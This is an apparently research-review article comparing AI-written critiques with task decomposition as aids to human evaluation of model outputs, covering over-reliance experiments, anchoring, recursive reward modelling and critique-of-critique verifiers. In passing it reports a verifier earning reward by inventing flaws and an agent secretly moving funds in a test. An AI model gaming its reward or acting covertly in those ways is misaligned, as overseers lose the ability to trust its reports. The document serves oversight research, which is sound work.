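The assistant's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Unaided raters from an online platform were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Most raters would therefore have scored higher by copying the assistant.

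But people did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The majority of raters judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement was only 1.6 percentage points because people's 10.8-point lead applied to about 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

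### Quotes helped, verdicts misled

Next, the researchers tested whether the assistant could help people with these hard sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each. One group had no assistance, eight saw different parts of the assistant's report, and one saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned all the assisted groups that the assistant could be wrong. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five conditions.

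| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Full report without the confidence score | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

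The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown better.

People who saw the full report benefited most from the assistant when it was right but did much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Adding the confidence score produced a similar pattern. A verdict with only a confidence score also made people do significantly worse when the assistant was wrong, but a verdict alone had no clear effect in those cases. People seem to have trusted a verdict more when something else appeared to support it.

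The quotes were the only form of help that improved accuracy where the assistant was right without reducing it where the assistant was wrong. One reason may be that when the assistant finds the right passage but misreads it, a person who sees only the passage can still reach the right answer. The quotes also had to match the source word for word, which kept the assistant from inventing them, though it could still choose them badly.

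The evidence that quotes help is weaker than the evidence that full reports mislead. If quotes had no effect, an overall difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look this good about 19% of the time. Quotes did significantly better than the opposed reports and than a verdict with a confidence score, but not than the other six. The harm from the full report when the assistant was wrong is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

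Paying people to be accurate did not prevent over-reliance. In a separate test, both unaided raters and raters with the full report could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unaided raters did better with the bonus than without it, but raters with the full report still did much worse than unaided raters. Haste is not an obvious explanation, because people were slower with every form of help than they were alone.

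### Help matters less as raters improve

To see how quotes affected majority votes, the researchers collected more ratings per sentence in another round and let earlier participants return. The majority was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Using the majority's verdicts on those sentences and the assistant's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

This is the best result in *Human-AI Complementarity*, but the quotes may not explain all of the increase from 89.3%. The comparison was with unaided ratings from the first round, and some of the people who saw quotes had practised since then. Individual raters with quotes were right on 75.1% of the hard sentences, and in a later round, people from the same pool were right on 74.1% of them without help.

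That later round compared helped and unaided raters at the same time, with an average of 471 people in each of four conditions. Across all 1,918 sentences, individual unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotes no longer produced a significant improvement. When human verdicts replaced the assistant's on the hard sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotes. Showing raters the full report with its confidence score lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

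Quotes would plausibly help less once people had become better at finding evidence themselves, while a persuasive wrong verdict could still mislead them. But the researchers did not assign people to practise, so some of the improvement may have come from better or more interested raters returning. The majority votes are also hard to compare between rounds, because the first unaided majority is 80.6% in the paper's main text but 84.7% in an appendix. The higher figure would leave little improvement by the later round, when the majority was 85.8%.

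A trial with new raters may therefore overestimate how much help will benefit them after a few weeks. Developers who use assisted ratings to train models would need to keep some raters unaided and repeat the comparison as both groups gain experience.

### People can look for evidence and still defer

If the only problem were that people accept answers without looking into them, making them do research would be a simple remedy. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and the participants had a reason to believe the model because they knew it was right most of the time.

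The researchers paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching online for the correct answer, without using other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list began with questions about the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the possible answers.

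Such a list is close to a set of subtasks, but it did not help. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Experts thought that for each wrong answer, at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, though often fewer than half of the questions were likely to do so. So people may have had trouble finding or interpreting the evidence, as well as being biased towards an answer they had already seen.

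In the other study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which was wrong about one of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still below the model's own 75%. People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40 (only about one in five of the model's mistakes), people caught it in a contradiction, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

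The overall figures imply that people accepted only about 82% of the model's right answers, so they lost more by doubting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. A scheme in which people check a model therefore has to be compared with simply accepting the model's answers, as well as with people working alone. This does not mean that people should never doubt a model.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In an unplanned analysis, this made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy overall. Si and colleagues had also reduced over-reliance by showing explanations for both sides, but people did no better with these than with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

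Some earlier evidence for assisted evaluation was more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond a single exchange with the model. They suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy can produce good results without anyone evaluating the model's answers, but it works less well as models become able to answer nearly every question the evaluators can.

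### Who draws the conclusion?

None of these experiments compared critiques with decomposition, so we can only infer what they imply about the two methods. A critique normally contains a conclusion, such as that the second function in the frost program crashes on an empty file, so it resembles the reasoning and verdicts that people over-relied on. A subtask can instead give the evaluator something to judge, such as the function and a description of what it should do, which is closer to providing quotes.

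Splitting the task does not by itself protect against over-reliance. The DeepMind assistant's full report was divided into claims, but people still trusted its wrong verdicts. People would probably also defer to a model's answer if it came with a subtask. The contractors who judged book summaries had to trust the model's shorter summaries because they could not check them against the book.

Critiques can also leave the conclusion to the evaluator. A critic could ask what the averaging function does when the file is empty, without claiming that it crashes. The evaluator would have to work that out, which might prevent some deference. But this gives up part of what makes critiques useful, since confirming a specific flaw is supposed to be easier than finding it. An evaluator who programs very little may not be able to answer the question, or to draw a conclusion from a subtask that contains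 only raw material. The raters who benefited from quotes were already better than the assistant at judging the sentences. People evaluating work that is beyond them would lack that advantage and might do better to defer.

A critique may influence people even when it gives no overall verdict. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and asked each to rate the paper out of ten. The critique listed strengths and weaknesses but no rating. The researchers gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible explanation, in which an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it.

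This result comes from only one paper and four people, so it is a reason to investigate anchoring but not good evidence of its size. Two of the four did not open the paper, so they had little to go on besides the AI's list of weaknesses. Still, the written justifications suggest how a critique could steer people, because nearly all the weaknesses they mentioned were on that list. One exception, that the paper's procedure would be hard to reproduce, came from someone who had opened the paper. The developers who started from ChatGPT's code reviews similarly tended to focus on the places it had pointed out, and contractors using CriticGPT deleted its comments more readily than they added their own.

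Anchoring would make assisted ratings look more reliable than they are. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, but raters who have all read the same critique may agree because they noticed the flaws it mentioned and missed the others. Asking evaluators for a rating before and after they see the critique would show how much it changed their ratings. Evaluators who know which flaws they found by themselves may also be less likely to treat the critic's list as complete.

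## Has either method been shown to work better than the other?

Nobody seems to have tested the two methods against each other. Two searches of the research archive arXiv found no experiment in which comparable groups judged the same outputs, one with critiques and the other in parts. Two searches could easily miss one, and AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The best-known studies of each method don't include a comparison. Saunders and colleagues write that they did not compare critiques with other forms of assistance, and that explanations may be more natural for many tasks. Wen and colleagues compared faulty programs with versions split in three different ways, but no group got the original program with a critic's comments. The critic in their method comments on how a program has been split, not on what is wrong with the program.

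### The closest experiments

Two recent experiments compared decomposition with showing people several possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some people answered them alone. Others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third group received a list of subtasks and answered the ones on which the model had low confidence. The model then combined all the subtask answers.

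On the 122 questions kept for testing, human accuracy was 28.4% without help and 38.3% with the two suggested answers, about the same as the model's 37.7%. With subtasks, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, did not change on questions about deception, and fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each of these three figures comes from a few dozen questions at most. The researchers also combined each group's answers with the model's, using confidence to choose between them, and found no significant difference between the three combinations.

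The paper's description of its method says that people with subtasks could see the model's proposed answers, but its discussion of over-reliance says they could not. The inconsistency matters because the researchers found signs of over-reliance with the suggested answers but not with the subtasks.

A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions and up to three suggested answers. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The small advantage for subtasks could come from the models or the raters rather than the method. Claude Sonnet wrote the suggested answers and Gemini wrote the subtasks, because the researchers could not afford to test both methods with both models. They also recruited each group in a separate study and have no record of random assignment.

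On a set of questions about different cultures, people given subtasks mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of producing their own. The model had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

Both kinds of help made people less accurate on questions the model got wrong. On questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with suggested answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with subtasks. The researchers identified these questions from answers the models gave separately, which were not always the answers people saw. Even so, the similar declines give little reason to think subtasks protect people from a model's mistakes.

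Even with a perfect design, neither experiment would have shown which method works better, because both gave people suggested answers to adopt rather than critiques, which point out flaws for people to confirm or reject.

### Why the published gains cannot be ranked

Without a direct comparison, the methods are hard to rank, because the separate studies of them measured different things. Critiques raised the share of planted flaws that contractors found in summaries by 18 percentage points, while subtasks raised the share of faulty programs that programmers repaired by 33 points. McAleese and colleagues used another measure in their study of CriticGPT.

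| Study | Help | Main measure | What people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Critiques of summaries | Planted flaws found | They had to list any flaws they could find |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critiques of programs | Which critique raters preferred | For planted bugs, raters knew what the bug was |
| Wen and colleagues | Programs split into functions | Programs repaired | The program was faulty, and tests showed when they had fixed it |

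Repairing a program usually requires more than finding the fault, so some of the programmers may have found faults they couldn't fix. But they had tests to guide them, unlike people judging a summary. Raters' preferences between critiques are a different kind of measure, because raters may prefer a thorough critique of a bug that an evaluator would have found anyway.

Even with the same measure, the size of an improvement depends on how it is expressed. In the programming study, non-experts had the larger relative increase in repairs, but experts cut their failures by 77%, compared with 48% for non-experts. It is therefore hard to say which group benefited more within one study, and comparing improvements between studies with different models, tasks and evaluators means very little.

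### How the answer depends on the flaws

A simple calculation shows what would decide the matter. All its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a critic points out any given flaw, whether local or cross-part, 54% of the time. A person who reads the whole output without help notices it 27% of the time. If these chances are independent and the evaluator accepts every correct critique, the chance of finding the flaw is

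1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.66.

Suppose also that people who check the output part by part catch 80% of local flaws but only 30% of cross-part flaws. If a share s of all flaws is cross-part, they catch

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s = 0.8 − 0.5s.

The two methods catch equally many flaws when s, the share of flaws that are cross-part, is about 27%. Decomposition catches 75% of flaws if only 10% are cross-part and 55% if half are, while critiques catch 66% in both cases.

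The break-even point depends heavily on how often evaluators accept correct critiques. If they accept only half, the critic's contribution falls from 54% to 27%, and the chance of finding a flaw falls to 1 − 0.73 × 0.73, or about 47%. Decomposition then does better as long as fewer than about 67% of flaws are cross-part. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Flaws caught with critiques | Cross-part share at which the methods are equal |
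|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 27% |
| Evaluators accept half of the correct critiques | 47% | 67% |
| The critic finds every flaw the reader would notice alone | 54% | 52% |
| Part-by-part checking catches 70% of local flaws, not 80% | 66% | 9% |
| Part-by-part checking catches 50% of cross-part flaws, not 30% | 66% | 45% |

These changes are all plausible, so the calculation cannot show which method is better in practice. It does show what researchers would need to measure, including the share of flaws that are cross-part, which nobody seems to know for ordinary AI outputs. The summary experiment offers a hint, since most of the model's critiques were about missing content. Whether this favours critiques depends on how people split the task. If each person gets one passage of the source text and checks whether the summary covers its main points, many omissions become visible within a single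 subtask. A better split can therefore reduce the cross-part share.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, treats all flaws as equally important, and assumes that the aim is to find as many flaws as possible. An evaluator may only need to decide whether to accept the output. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares critiques of critiques to depth-first search, which follows one line of inquiry as far as it goes, and decomposition to breadth-first search, which covers many lines at once. Following one line can be enough to reject an output, but approving it requires checking many, because a flaw could be anywhere. A method could therefore be better at preventing bad approvals but no better at explaining rejections.

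### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would use the same model to write the critiques, split the outputs and answer any subtasks that people don't handle. Otherwise one method might do better only because it used a better model. *Human-AI Complementarity* avoided this problem by showing raters different parts of the same assistant's report.

Researchers would assign evaluators at random to one of three groups: no help, critiques or decomposition. Every group would get the same total time for each output. If one person with critiques has 30 minutes, three people who each check a part might have eight minutes apiece, leaving six for someone to combine their verdicts. Any time spent splitting the task must also count toward the 30 minutes. The unaided evaluators also need the full 30 minutes, or the trial may only show that extra time helps.

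The model should also judge every output alone, once by critiquing the whole output and once by completing all the subtasks, because people helped by a model sometimes do worse than they would by copying its answers.

The outputs would need planted flaws of both kinds and also natural flaws, since CriticGPT's advantage over human reviewers was smaller on natural flaws than on planted bugs. Experts with much more time than the evaluators could look for natural flaws beforehand. They would also have to check any unexpected flaws the evaluators reported, so that real discoveries don't count as false alarms. The trial would need some outputs without flaws to measure false alarms properly.

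Whoever splits the outputs should not know where the flaws are, or they might write a subtask that gives one away. Once the split is fixed, someone else can label each flaw as local or cross-part before the evaluators start. The researchers should also decide how to combine the verdicts on the parts before they see the results, which Ought did not do in its film review experiment.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose one method really finds 45% of flaws and the other 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive if the methods are equally good, each group needs about

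(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.15² ≈ 170

independent judgements of flawed outputs. With decomposition, the verdicts on all the parts of one output count as a single judgement. The trial would need 170 judgements for each kind of flaw to detect a difference of this size in both.

Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, because some people are consistently better than others. If each person judges ten outputs and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 320 per group. Judging by its standard errors, the summary experiment probably had around 80 to 100 judgements per group for planted flaws. That was enough to show that critiques helped, but a trial of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more between two methods.

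Small mistakes in handling the data can make the wrong method look better. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes two such mistakes, which the researchers found and corrected. In one dataset, the unaided group included old ratings by mistake, so each question had about seven ratings without help and three with it. Larger groups tend to vote more accurately, so the help looked harmful. In another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of unaided ratings but only 0.08% of those from people with subtasks, because unaided people could type their answers in formats it did not recognise. This produced most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset. A trial comparing critiques with subtasks could have the same kind of problem, because one group would probably write comments on a whole output while the other gave verdicts on its parts.

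### How far FindTheFlaws would help

*FindTheFlaws*, a collection by Recchia and colleagues of correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems, could supply some of the material for comparing the two methods. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the error is or what is wrong.

| Dataset | Usable material | What the annotations cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 solutions | Nature of the error |
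| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 382 solutions | First error |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 190 solutions | First error |
| Python650 (programming) | 1,266 arguments about whether programs are correct | Problems with the argument |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | 372 solutions | Each of about 4,000 sentences |

GPQA Diamond Plus contains 191 faulty and 191 sound solutions, which is enough for the comparison above if each group judges every solution once. CELS suits decomposition particularly well because experts labelled each sentence, so researchers can give people separate sentences and compare their verdicts with the experts'.

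Researchers can also use the annotations to check whether evaluators reject a solution for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from faulty ones, but worse at identifying the error. In the hardest part of Python650, the arguments contain the right verdict on a program but the wrong explanation of its flaw. The best model identified the problem with these arguments 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the human baseline. If a trial scored only verdicts, either method could get credit for finding flaws that nobody had identified.

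The main thing missing is a label for whether each flaw is confined to one part or spans several. Labels on individual sentences also record omissions poorly, because an omission has no sentence to mark. Researchers would have to classify the existing flaws and probably insert more that span several parts.

The solutions are also short (about 10 to 13 sentences in CELS), so people can easily read them in full. To help, splitting the evaluation into subtasks would mainly have to make up for missing expertise rather than save reading. The faulty solutions also generally reach a wrong final answer, so an evaluator who can work out the right answer may reject one without finding its flaw. That would not be possible with many long reports or programs.

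Many of the flaws are at least partly artificial, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that deceptive models might make different kinds of errors. The models they tested already matched or exceeded their estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers suggest using a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. This would be a cheap way to test the design, but it would not show how often people accept a wrong critique or defer to a model's answer to a subtask.

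## How can critiques and decomposition be combined?

Developers can use critiques and decomposition together, and each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A critic can comment on the parts of an output one at a time, choose which parts people should check, look for gaps in how someone has split a task, or review another critic's comments. Researchers have tried versions of all these, but in most of the experiments models did the checking rather than people.

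### Splitting the output and critiquing each part

With the frost program, the critic would get one function at a time, along with the purpose of the whole program. An evaluator would then decide which of the comments on all three functions were right. A critic that reads a long output all at once may write a few comments and stop, but here it has to examine every part.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tried combining critiques and decomposition on mathematical proofs, using only models. A model checked each proof as a whole in the first round, then each half, then each quarter. If the model reported an error in any check, the proof failed and skipped the remaining rounds. A proof that reaches the third round gets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, while one with an obvious mistake may need only one.

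On 1,000 human-graded proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of the faulty ones when it checked each whole proof once (a figure implied by the paper's combined scores) and 81.6% when it used gradual splitting. Part of this gain comes from checking more often, but gradual splitting also did better than repeated whole-proof checks at a similar cost.

The model also rejected more of the proofs that the graders had called correct, 15% rather than 8.3%. The researchers examined 20 of these rejections and found that 10 identified a critical error the graders had missed, six identified a minor one, and only four were groundless. Splitting gives a poor critic more chances to raise false alarms, and for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 out of 20 rejections were groundless.

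Splitting an output into parts can also hide flaws that involve more than one part, so some systems check the whole output again at the end. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research in mathematics, reviewers first examine separate sections of a proof. A final reviewer then reads the complete proof as one argument, looking for results used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change between sections, missing cases, and a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem. When a flaw lies between two sections, the reviewer names both. This approach would suit the mismatch between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which CriticGPT could attach to only one quoted passage at a time.

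This works for models that can read the whole proof. If a person does the final review, they have to read the long output that splitting was supposed to spare them.

### Letting critiques choose which parts to check

A critic can instead read the whole output first and flag the parts most likely to be faulty. People then check only those parts closely. This takes less work than checking everything, but people will probably miss flaws in the parts the critic doesn't flag.

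McAleese and colleagues used critiques in a similar way to choose which supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers people should review again. When they started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest, reviewers were more likely to find a problem, and the critiques contained fewer false alarms.

To see how much time this could save, suppose a program has 20 parts, one of which contains a local flaw. Checking a part takes five minutes, and a person who checks the faulty part notices the flaw 80% of the time. The critic flags five parts, and the faulty part is among them 70% of the time.

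| Parts people check | Time | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100 minutes | 80% |
| Five chosen at random | 25 minutes | 20% |
| The five flagged parts | 25 minutes | 56% |
| The five flagged parts and three others at random | 40 minutes | 61% |

Checking only the flagged parts catches the flaw if the critic flags the right part and the person then notices the flaw, which has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of happening. That is 70% of the detection rate of a full check, in a quarter of the time. Also checking three of the 15 unflagged parts at random adds 0.3 × 3/15 × 0.8 = 4.8 percentage points.

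That is a small gain for 15 minutes' work, but the audit is also needed to estimate how much the critic misses. Across 1,000 such programs, people would find about 560 flaws in flagged parts and 48 in audited ones. Since they audit a fifth of the unflagged parts, a full check of those parts would find about 240. The critic therefore flagged about 560 of the 800 flaws that people can notice, or 70%. If the verdicts are used for training, the audit also gives some chance of penalising flaws that the critic never flags.

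The example assumes that people can judge a part in five minutes without studying the rest of the program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares one check of a whole claim with several checks of its parts, using the same total human effort. Each smaller check gets less effort, and a sound claim passes only if every check goes right. For sound claims, splitting therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier. If the person checking a function needs ten minutes to understand how the program uses it, most of the time saved is lost.

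### Critiquing the way a task is split

A critic can also review the plan for an evaluation before anyone carries it out. Leike and colleagues suggested that one assistant could propose how to split an evaluation and a second could point out what the split omits. With the frost program, the second assistant might notice that the list has no question about whether the units agree. This takes fairly little work, because the assistant only has to read the questions and the program's purpose. In the test where an AI agent secretly moved funds, such a critic might have noticed that none of the 14 subtasks covered suspicious behaviour.

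Wen and colleagues used critiques of this kind to produce the split programs that people found easier to repair. GPT-4 first splits a program without special guidance. A critic model then predicts what people would criticise about the split if they used it to repair the program. Another model uses these criticisms to produce several revised splits, and a ranking model compares them in pairs to choose the one that should help people most.

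The models learn these roles from pairs of better and worse splits that people had already tried. The researchers chose pairs in which the strengths people described in one split matched the weaknesses they described in the other. The criticism is in ordinary language, so a person can edit it before the revision, for example to ask that a complicated subtask be split more finely.

People repaired programs faster and more successfully with the revised splits than with splits GPT-4 had made without this process. In a separate test, GPT-4 tried to repair the programs itself. On one set of problems, 21.7% of programs passed every test after repair with the revised splits, compared with 19.2% with the ordinary ones. On another set, the figures were 12.5% and 8.3%. These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from the critiques and how much from choosing among several versions.

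The critic in this system looks for splits that make repair difficult. It is not required to check that the subtasks cover everything, which is the job Leike and colleagues proposed for a critic. A critic with that job could still overlook the same question as the model that made the split, and people could still answer a question wrongly even if the list were complete.

### Critiquing the critiques, with models only

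A long output may receive dozens of critiques, and the evaluator must work out which are right. A second critic can help by judging whether each reported flaw is real and how serious it is. This reduces false alarms but cannot reveal a flaw that no critique mentions, unless the second critic also searches the output for flaws.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined critiques with decomposition in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Their system divides a mathematical solution into smaller and smaller pieces, and a model looks for errors in each piece while still seeing the whole solution. A validator then examines each proposed error separately and classifies it as false, minor or substantial. The system repeats this judgement several times to estimate how likely the validator is to call the error substantial. The solution's score is the highest of these estimates, so a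 solution with three proposed errors estimated at 10%, 20% and 90% scores 90%.

The system rejects solutions that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a human expert. The threshold is meant to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. The system left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than having models vote on whole solutions, and 57% fewer when the researchers trained the validator for its job. No experts took part in these benchmark tests, so the figures count reviews that would have been necessary. The researchers set the threshold using solutions whose validity they knew, so it might reject more valid solutions than intended on a new kind of problem.

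The same model judged specific errors better than whole solutions. On one set of research-level problems, it scored 0.90 on errors and 0.68 on solutions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, although the two scores come from judging different things.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used critiques of critiques to train a verifier, a model that describes the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Initially, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws.

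To prevent this, experts rated a sample of the verifier's comments for accuracy and justification, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If an expert gives a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gives it 0.5 but justifies the score with an invented problem now earns 1 × 0 = 0 instead of 1.

The average quality of the verifier's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the improvement may be partly an artefact. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a model to grade verifiers' comments, but that model must judge strictly against an expert's account of the errors, which makes it harder for an invented flaw to score well.

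Shao and colleagues later used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs without people. The verifier examines each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks any problems it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the lowest-scoring reports, the proof gets that low score. If none of the reports reveals a genuine problem, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling. The researchers say quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give a figure. If the verifier missed a flaw every time, the proof would get full marks, and training on that label would teach the verifier to keep missing the flaw.

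*ScalePRM* (2025) also combines decomposition with critiques of critiques. One model checks a solution step by step, another reviews the verdict on each step, including whether the first model missed an error, and a final stage merges the verdicts and reviews into a corrected check.

### Do people judge critiques of critiques better?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports experiments with 32 people, all of whom had bachelor's degrees and most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. Some answered multiple-choice questions alone. Others saw two answers to a question, wrote a critique comparing them, and then chose an answer themselves. Others compared two critiques in the same way, and on two of the tests a further group compared two critiques of critiques.

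In a second set of experiments, a model wrote all the material and a person made only the final judgement. These experiments used harder questions, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| What people judged | Maths, written by people | English, written by people | Maths, written by Qwen2.5-72B | English, written by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answered alone) | 66.3% | 49.1% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
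| Two answers | 82.5% | 58.1% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Two critiques | 90.6% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| Two critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 71.9% |

When people wrote everything, accuracy rose at each level. Each level also takes more work, so the researchers compared it with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. In maths, people at the last level, who judged critiques of critiques, were right 93.8% of the time. That level takes about as much work as seven separate answers, and a vote among seven answers was right 85.9% of the time. A vote among people judging critiques was right 91.2% of the time, only about two questions out of 64 below the last level. This is good evidence that seeing other people's work helps, but weak evidence that the last level adds anything.

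The results with AI-written material are mixed. The biggest improvement came when people first saw the model's answers. Going from critiques to critiques of critiques raised accuracy in only one of four cases (two tests, each with a larger and a smaller model). People usually did slightly better than the model had done at the level below, so they were not just copying it. However, the researchers had removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Its answers and critiques would be most likely to share a mistake on the questions it always got wrong.

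When models did every step, critiques of any kind rarely improved the original answers much. These models are now old, and the verifiers trained in 2025 and 2026 suggest that models can learn to judge critiques much better.

### Using each assistant to train the next

Critiques of critiques can also be a stage in recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge without help, such as commenting on short programs. They then use its comments to rate longer programs, and developers train a programming model on those ratings. The improved assistants help people judge a harder task, by writing critiques or answering subquestions, and the process repeats.

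McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of this process. They did not know when a further step would become worthwhile, or whether critiques would work well in it. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the next step could be training models on ratings people made with a critic's help. Developers could then treat writing critiques as the base task and train "critiquers of critiquers" to help people judge the critiques.

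Saunders and colleagues describe what this could achieve in terms of logic. With one critic, the aim is to find an answer to which there is no critique that a person would accept:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

In words, there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, the person finds that the answer survives, which is what φ means here. With a critic of critiques, the aim becomes

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z).

There is now an answer x such that every critique y has a reply z that shows the person why the critique fails. The person only has to judge the reply, so in principle they can supervise answers they could not judge from critiques alone. Debate relies on similar reasoning. But the formulas cover every possible critique, while a real critic writes only a few, so a bad answer can still pass if the critic never raises the critique that would defeat it.

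Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow from one step to the next. A critic that overlooks a type of flaw will distort the ratings used to train the next assistant, which may then overlook the same flaw. Leike and colleagues suggested using several assistants, or training some to look for one another's mistakes. They also expected people's share of the evaluation to shrink with each step, which would make inherited mistakes harder to notice.

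### Do the two methods miss the same flaws?

The benefit of combining critiques with decomposition depends on how often both miss the same flaw. Suppose again that the critic flags 70% of flaws and people who check every part notice 80%. If their misses are independent, both find a flaw 56% of the time, and at least one finds it 94% of the time. The table shows how these figures change if the misses are related.

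| Relationship between the errors | Flaws caught by checking only flagged parts | Flaws caught by checking every part and reading the critiques |
|---|---|---|
| The critic finds only flaws that people would notice anyway | 70% | 80% |
| Independent errors | 56% | 94% |
| Every flaw the critic misses is one that people notice | 50% | 100% |

Overlap is therefore useful when the critic is meant to save time, because people will recognise more of the flaws in the parts it flags. It is harmful when the aim of using both methods is to catch more flaws, and in the worst case critiques add nothing to a full check. The last column assumes that people accept every correct critique, so over-reliance and false alarms would make the real results worse.

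The two methods probably catch somewhat different flaws. A critic that reads the whole program may notice the mismatch of units, while a person who carefully checks the averaging function may notice that it crashes on an empty file. But some flaws are subtle enough to escape both. If the same model splits the task, answers the subquestions and writes the critiques, it may make the same mistake in all three.

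Experiments with models suggest that repeated judgements often share mistakes. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes on whole solutions soon stopped helping, and Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly helped. In the recursive critique experiments, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when it compared two correct answers, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. At the next two levels, it recovered from two wrong inputs less than 2% of the time. These tests used questions the model found difficult, so it may have lacked the knowledge to answer some of them correctly whatever it was shown.

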